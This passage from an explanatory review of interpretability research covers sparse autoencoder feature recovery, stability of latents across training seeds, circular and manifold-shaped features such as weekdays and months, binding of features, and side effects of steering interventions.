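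Their uniqueness theorem has two conditions. First, different combinations of features must give clearly different vectors. Formally, there must be a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The limit is 2K because the difference between two lists with K nonzero entries each can have up to 2K. The pentagon of five features in a plane fails this condition for K = 2, since features 1 and 3 together can give the same vector as feature 2 alone.

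The second condition, richness, is that the features occur in varied enough combinations. For K = 2, any two features must occur together at infinitely many ratios of strength, so that no finite number of lines through the origin contains all the results. For larger K, any K features must occur together in combinations that no finite number of subspaces with fewer than K dimensions can contain.

Under these conditions, any other exact description with M directions and at most K active at a time contains the same directions in a different order. Every exact description must allow at least K active directions at a time, and one with fewer than M directions must allow at least 2K. Competing descriptions must also satisfy the first condition. The theorem does not rule out descriptions with more than M directions that allow K or more to be active at a time.

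The French-and-questions layer has two exact descriptions because it fails the richness condition. French and question each have a fixed strength, so every French question gives the same vector, and one extra direction can describe them all. If the two strengths varied freely, French questions would fill a wedge of the plane, and no finite list of directions could describe each one with a single direction. However, richness is an idealisation, because no finite set of inputs can satisfy it when K is at least two.

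The theorem shows what follows if the postulate is true, but it doesn't establish whether the postulate is true of any network. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate, given how much SAEs differ in practice.

### A feature that never occurs without its parent

Hierarchies also break the richness condition. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", no input shows "dog" without its parent. Peng and colleagues use an identity to show how much freedom this leaves. If feature j occurs only when feature i does, then for any λ ≥ 0

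zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Let "animal" have direction (1, 0) and "dog" have direction (0, 1). A text about a dog has strength 2 for "animal" and 1 for "dog", so its vector is (2, 1). With λ = 2, the strength of "animal" becomes 4 and the direction of "dog" becomes (−2, 1). The sum is 4(1, 0) + 1(−2, 1), which is still (2, 1). A text about a cat has no "dog" component, so its strengths and vector stay the same.

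In both descriptions, "animal" is active on every animal text and "dog" is active on every dog text. But the cosine between the two "dog" directions is only 0.45. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, they would count as different latents, although the same inputs activate them. Some of the differences between SAEs could therefore be in the directions of their latents rather than in which inputs they group together.

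A negative λ can produce absorption. With λ = −2, the strength of "animal" falls to zero on the dog text and the "dog" direction becomes (2, 1), so the "dog" latent alone represents both features. This split fails if another text has "animal" at 2 and "dog" at 1.5, because the strength of "animal" would have to be −1. Peng and colleagues rule out negative values of λ by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent.

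### Testing the recovery principle

Real SAEs usually have fewer latents than there are features, and they do not reconstruct activations exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that as such SAEs grow, they recover more of the features, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle. The proof requires the SAE to allow the right number of active latents and come reasonably close to the best possible reconstruction. It also requires any two features to occur apart often enough, since nothing can separate two that always occur together. A further theorem extends the principle to simple hierarchies.

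The intuition comes from an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort by using one word for the pair. As soon as a tree appears alone, separate words work better.

An SAE is formally guaranteed to recover a feature only if that feature is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the SAE's capacity combined. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/*i*², quadrupling the number of latents only doubles the number of guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

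Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

The first prediction was that many latents in small SAEs should reappear in every larger one, and about 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents did. The second was that SAEs trained on different texts should share latents. Between 26 and 59% of their directions matched, depending on the pair of datasets. The baseline was principal components, the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of those matched, so the SAEs' overlap is unlikely to come only from similarity between the datasets.

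The third prediction was that a large enough SAE should contain both parents and children. Across word prefixes, places and biological species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level of the hierarchy best. In some cases a parent disappeared as SAEs grew and then came back. For the Gemini model, the latent that best matched "starts with a" was active on these shares of words:

| Latents in the SAE | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
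|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, which also carried part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, the parent and the children all had separate latents. This supports the idea that splitting can disappear as SAEs get larger. But the largest SAEs also allowed 128 active latents, while the smaller ones allowed 32, and the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use 128 too. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore matter more than size. In a set of SAEs that Shi and colleagues describe, absorption increased with both width and sparsity. According to the theory, it should eventually fall if the SAEs also allow enough active latents.

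The evidence is still narrow. It comes from embedding models, while most SAE research studies chatbots and text generators, whose internal activations Peng and colleagues name as the next thing to test. The directions also still depended on the seed. On the Gemini model, 91.8% of directions matched between two SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and only 54.5% with 32,768. The number of matches rose from 470 to 17,856 even as the share fell, which fits a theory that guarantees matches only for the most common features. But the theory does not predict the share, so a considerably lower figure would also have fitted it.

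### Stable and unstable latents

Latents can differ widely in how consistently they reappear across training runs, which an average rate of agreement does not show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger SAEs and required the encoder directions to match as well.

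Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones. This was true even though they switched off four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for those being active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Longer training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

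Together, the directions of the unstable latents occupied a smaller region of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and much the same region in every run. Different SAEs may therefore find the same region but divide it differently, just as two people can draw different axes on the same plane. However, the region still took up around 60% of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap between runs would have occurred by chance.

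Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how this could happen. They placed 80 feature directions freely in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in run after run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many combinations of those 20 directions give the same vector, so the directions fail the first condition of the uniqueness theorem. Only the plane was recoverable, not the 20 separate features in it. Related activations that lie on a curved shape, or manifold, could cause similar instability.

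No one knows how many of GPT-2's unstable latents have this cause. If some do, the single split would include both individual directions and larger regions, with no preferred way to divide the regions.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the method

An ordinary SAE's encoder estimates the strength of every latent in one step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that poor estimates were pulling the directions off course during training. They replaced the encoder with a search, for each input h, for the non-negative strengths a that minimise

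½‖h − Wa − b‖² + λΣaⱼ,

where the columns of W are the current directions and b is an offset. Their method then adjusts the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

On artificial data, this recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including ones where ordinary SAEs failed. On two vision models and two small language models, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for strengths than the average for six SAE designs, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing design on each measure. The networks and the data were the same throughout, so at least some of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs came from how they were trained.

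Other choices also affect how much runs agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) used suitably chosen TopK SAEs on language-model activations and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK design.

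The features a method finds can also depend on the size of the dictionary. A smaller dictionary that Choi and colleagues trained on the vision model CLIP had one latent for golden retrievers, while a larger one had six related latents, for things such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Agreement between seeds at each size therefore doesn't show which level of detail the network itself uses.

### Agreement between runs is not proof of use

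Principal component analysis normally gives the same directions in every run on the same data, but this doesn't prove that a network computes with principal components. SAEs trained in the same way can also agree on a misleading latent, because they share the same biases. For example, if the sparsity penalty favours merging "starts with S" into "short", the SAEs may merge them in every run.

The agreement could also come from structure in the text that the network does not use. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents became rare, although many latents still had convincing descriptions. Stable latents therefore depend on something the network learned, but this may still be a by-product that later layers ignore.

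Researchers have to intervene on a latent to find out what it does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in tests on a system with known features, a latent that was never active for a feature could still steer that feature precisely. Researchers who looked only at when latents were active would have missed this connection.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching latents from SAEs trained with different seeds have similar effects on a vision model's output. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending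 on the model, the layer and the number of latents. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

Two latents can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image, which is one reason a match can fail. The usual threshold is also loose, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. Even if two such latents were always active together and equally strongly, their contributions would differ by 77% of the size of either one.

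Two latents that pass Li's test have similar effects on the network, which is better evidence than similar directions. But they would also pass if both SAEs had merged the same two features into one latent.

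## Are the features independent of one another?

The decomposability hypothesis would fail if people could understand a network's features only in groups, even if researchers agreed on a list of those features. The days of the week look like such a group, because language models represent them as points around a circle.

### Weekdays on a circle

If the days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so both coordinates are needed to identify the day.

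Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, developed a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is really a combination of simpler ones. The test allows any rotation and shift of the axes and then divides the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes meets either of two conditions:

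- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two sets of inputs that do not overlap, and one set needs fewer dimensions because b is zero throughout it. Dog breeds with one axis each would be an example.

A continuous circle meets neither condition. However the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line meets the circle at more than two points. If the inputs fall on exactly seven points of the circle, the case is borderline, because a line through two of those points contains two sevenths of the inputs.

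Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores instead. The first is the smallest amount of information, across all rotations, that one coordinate gives about the other, which was 0.95 bits for the weekdays. The second is the largest share of inputs lying close to a single line, which was 47.5%. They then grouped SAE latents with similar directions in GPT-2 and scored 1,000 of these clusters. The circles for weekdays, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other interpretable clusters.

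This test concerns statistical independence, which decomposability does not require. Showing that the circle matters as a unit therefore takes an intervention.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 although it has both circles, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

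In an experiment on Mistral and Llama, the activation vector for the named day was moved to another day's place on the circle, and everything outside the circle's plane was set to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. Tests with points inside and outside the circle showed that Mistral used the angle to identify the day.

This is good evidence that the two models use the circle as a unit for these problems. It counts against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not against decomposability, since people can still understand the circle on its own.

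### Linear but not one-dimensional

Whether the circle counts against linearity depends on how linearity is defined. Olah replied to this work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceding that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now wanted "linear" to mean only the second, which is that features combine by addition and that making a feature more intense scales its vector up.

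A whole circle can meet both conditions. The network adds the weekday's vector to those of other features, and a stronger "Tuesday" lies further out along the same ray, while a different day lies at a different angle. The circles that Engels and colleagues found roughly fit this description, because a further dimension tracks intensity and sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is more like a cone. They accept the distinction, and changed "Linear" in the title of an earlier version to "One-Dimensionally Linear" in the published one.

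Olah argues that it matters little whether features are one-dimensional. A probe for "Tuesday" still finds a direction even if the feature has several dimensions, because each ray has a fixed meaning. But if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

The wider definition needs a limit, because if a feature could have any number of dimensions, the entire activation vector could count as one feature and decomposability would be trivially true. Engels and colleagues set a limit in their revised superposition hypothesis, under which activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional features that cannot be reduced further.

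Olah also asks what distinguishes one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together, and suggests that continuity is a sign of a single feature. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle of days looks more like one feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar check on Mistral with phrases such as "very late on Monday". Phrases for late in a day lay towards the next day, and phrases for early in a day lay towards the previous one. This is only suggestive, because a mixture of separate "Monday" and "Tuesday" features would also lie between the two days.

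### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the idea from circles to curved shapes in general. They model an activation vector as

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ),

where each active concept *i* contributes a point mᵢ on its own manifold, and fᵢ places that point in the activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this becomes the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. The model keeps Olah's rule about addition but drops the rule about scaling, since moving outwards on a curved surface could change the meaning as well as the intensity. They offer it as a case that they can analyse exactly, without claiming that networks satisfy it.

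An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. It can also tile the manifold, with different latents responding to different stretches. In a messier case, called dilution, many overlapping latents represent the manifold together, and no compact group is enough to reconstruct it.

Bhalla and colleagues found that on artificial data containing 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the SAEs broke the manifolds into pieces, and with more they diluted them. They then trained five SAE designs on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, as rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year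 in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade.

They use this picture to explain two known problems with SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different latents because many ways of tiling the same curve are equally good. Steering, which means changing a latent to influence the output, may work poorly because pushing an activation along one latent's direction moves it off the curve. When they instead moved activations along a path between the average positions for different values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

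Manifolds are a plausible explanation for why latents differ between seeds and why steering can be unreliable. But parent and child features can also make latents differ between seeds, and overlapping directions can also make steering unreliable.

If several latents cover the same curve, each may mean little without the others. One-dimensional latents would then fail as units, but the curve itself could still be a feature that people understand on its own.

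### Circles from one-dimensional features

A circle can also appear when every feature is one-dimensional. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress these lists into fewer dimensions. Each word was a separate feature by construction. Yet the directions for the twelve months, projected onto their two main axes of variation, formed a circle in calendar order.

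The autoencoder saved capacity by giving overlapping directions to words that tend to appear together. January, for example, appears with December and February more often than with August. "December" even helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so they did not produce a false reading for it.

Whether such circles appear can depend on how tight the compression is. In a simpler test with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

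Correlation cannot explain every circle. Small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face form circles even though no two numbers occur together more often than chance. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes these circles to "value-coding" features, here the sine and cosine of an angle, each of which a weighted sum can read. Keeping only those values left the network 94% accurate, while removing them cut accuracy to 3%. On this account, the circle is two one-dimensional features plotted against each other. It would still fail the test for reducibility, because sine and cosine are statistically dependent.

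Peng and colleagues also defend one-dimensional features. They gave the Gemini embedding model all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31", and picked out twelve month-related latents from the 131,072 in an SAE. They discarded the latents' directions and kept only their activations on each date. Plotted along the two main axes of variation in these activations, the dates again formed a circle. Eight colour latents similarly reproduced the curved arrangement of 374 colours.

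The circle of months must therefore be present in the latents' pattern of activity, whatever their directions. If each date activated only its own month's latent, and always equally strongly, the twelve months would be equally far apart and no circle would stand out. So the latents for neighbouring months must be active on some of the same dates. But Bhalla and colleagues would expect the same overlap from latents that tile a continuous circle, so the reconstruction fits both accounts. Peng and colleagues chose the latents by inspection and did not test how the model uses them.

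### What would separate the accounts

If an input involves both January and July, their vectors would cancel in the circle's plane because the two months lie opposite each other. A network with twelve separate month features would need other dimensions to record that both are present. The Wikipedia autoencoder had these dimensions, since a linear readout recovered the individual months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). In the weekday experiments, the plane alone was nearly sufficient, but each prompt named only one day, so the experiments did not test whether the models can store two.

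*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also proposes testing whether the arrangement of features matches how often they occur together. A circle that forms without such correlations in the data probably reflects a value that the network computes. This test is hard to apply to months and weekdays, because ordinary text always contains the correlations.

A third test would place an activation halfway between those for Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model divided its probability between answers true of Tuesday and answers true of Wednesday, two separate features would explain the result. Answers that fit only the midnight between the two days would favour a continuous feature. The smooth changes that Bhalla and colleagues observed don't settle this, because probabilities would also change smoothly if one feature faded out while another faded in.

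For weekday arithmetic, the interventions support treating the whole circle as one feature. Other circles may have other causes. Whichever account is right in each case, the activations still split into understandable parts, so the dispute is more about the size and shape of the features than about decomposability.

### Red circles and blue squares

Relations between features are a harder case. In the compositional code for coloured shapes, the sum red + circle + blue + square could describe either a red circle with a blue square or a blue circle with a red square, so a network needs some other way to bind each colour to its shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways networks might do this and considers how each would affect the search for features.

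In matrix binding, the network transforms each object's features differently before adding them. With matrices A and B for the first and second object, the two scenes become

A(red + circle) + B(blue + square) and A(blue + circle) + B(red + square),

which are generally different. The cost is that "red" now has two directions, A·red and B·red. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features, and expect an SAE to list both as if they were unrelated. A person could still understand each one, as "the first object is red" or "the second object is red". Decomposability therefore survives, and so does linearity if each echo counts as a feature.

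Echoes could still mislead researchers. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current one. A probe for toxic language might find the echo that means "the previous word was toxic". Removing that echo might have little effect on the network's prediction of the next word if the network relies more on the current word. The best direction for predicting behaviour would then differ from the best direction for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a hypothetical example, but other researchers have reported such differences.

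The network could also use references. The vector for one word could contain a pointer to another word's position, or two words could have matching identifiers. The survey describes work by Feng and Steinhardt in which language models seem to treat two words as bound when parts of their activation vectors nearly match. The identifiers could be effectively random, as long as different ones are far enough apart.

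Identifiers are the hardest of these mechanisms to reconcile with decomposability. An identifier means nothing by itself, since an observer has to compare two words' vectors to learn anything from it. This conflicts with the wording that features are "independently understandable". But its role can stay the same whatever the other features are, as with Smith's loop counter, so it can satisfy the wording about stable meaning.

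Tensor binding instead multiplies the two vectors, making a grid of every product of their entries. Suppose red and circle are each (1, 0) in their own spaces, and blue and square are each (0, 1). Adding the grids for a red circle and a blue square gives a two-by-two grid with ones on one diagonal, while a blue circle and a red square give ones on the other. The network finds the colour of the circle by multiplying the combined grid by the circle vector.

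An SAE applied to such a code might find a latent for each pair. Thirty features can make 900 ordered pairs, compared with 60 echoes under matrix binding with two slots. Each pair would be understandable, but the description would lose much of the brevity that made decomposability attractive, and the SAE might never learn the rare pairs. Bricken and colleagues found latents like these, including one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

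### Evidence on binding

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a form of tensor binding on seven language models. They approximated a network's representation with

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a word or other element, rᵢ is its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b convert the result into an activation vector. When they put these approximations in place of the real representations, the models' behaviour changed little.

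When they edited the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that it described the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also fitted the approximation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This second result counts against a code with an unrelated feature for every pair of word and role, because the features for other pairs would not help predict the new one.

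The result supports a more complex form of decomposability. Words and roles are separate parts that people can understand, but a word does not have a single direction because its contribution depends on its role. This conflicts with linearity unless each word-role pair counts as a feature. For a fixed role, W(f ⊗ r) is a matrix applied to f. Tensor binding with a small set of roles is therefore a kind of matrix binding, and the good fit does not show that the network multiplies vectors internally.

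*Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models store information about several entities at a single word position, with a slot for the previous entity. This resembles matrix binding, in which the same property has a different direction in each slot.

### Changing one feature at a time

Separate change is another sense of "independent", and superposition makes it difficult because, as in the pentagon, raising one feature also changes the readings of its neighbours. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on how far the output after such a change can differ from the output after a perfectly isolated one. The part of the limit that comes from the change itself is proportional to

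δ²(d − 1)μ,

where δ is the size of the change, d is the number of features, and μ is the average squared cosine between two different features. Directions closer to right angles therefore give a tighter limit.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 65,536 latents trained with a penalty on overlapping directions. They inserted the SAE halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They then swapped the latent for one male first name with the latent for another in 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the output 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

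The reduction in side effects was smaller. The overlap between the model's wording before and after the swap was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 with none, and weaker penalties made it lower than having none. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the names were irrelevant to the answers, so preserving the arithmetic was an easy test. Because they retrained the model to suit the SAE, the experiment shows that training can make features easier to change separately, but not that ordinary networks already have such features.

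The penalty cannot push (d − 1)μ below d/m − 1, where m is the number of dimensions, because of a known inequality for unit-length directions. For 65,536 latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this lower limit is about 27. The typical cosine can still be as low as 0.02, so any one latent may barely affect another, but the small effects add up across the dictionary.

Overlapping directions do not always cause interference, because a later layer can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". If "cat" is stored as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Miller and colleagues' limit assumes that the model reads each feature along the direction that stores it. Even with different reading directions, no set of weights can remove all interference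 when there are more features than dimensions and any combination of features can occur.

Side effects are common enough in ordinary models that *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict them from an SAE before anyone changes a latent. It considers how far the effects spread to other latents and how much they vary between contexts. Spread is weak evidence against decomposability because some of it occurs when the network computes later features from earlier ones. For example, a change to "dog" should affect later features about barking. Variation between contexts is more relevant, since it could mean that the latent's role depends on what else is active.

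Miller and colleagues give a small example of such variation. One latent responded to text about aquariums and fish tanks. When they put it in place of the latent for "Mike" in a problem about writing letters, the model solved the problem but called the letter writer Aquaman.
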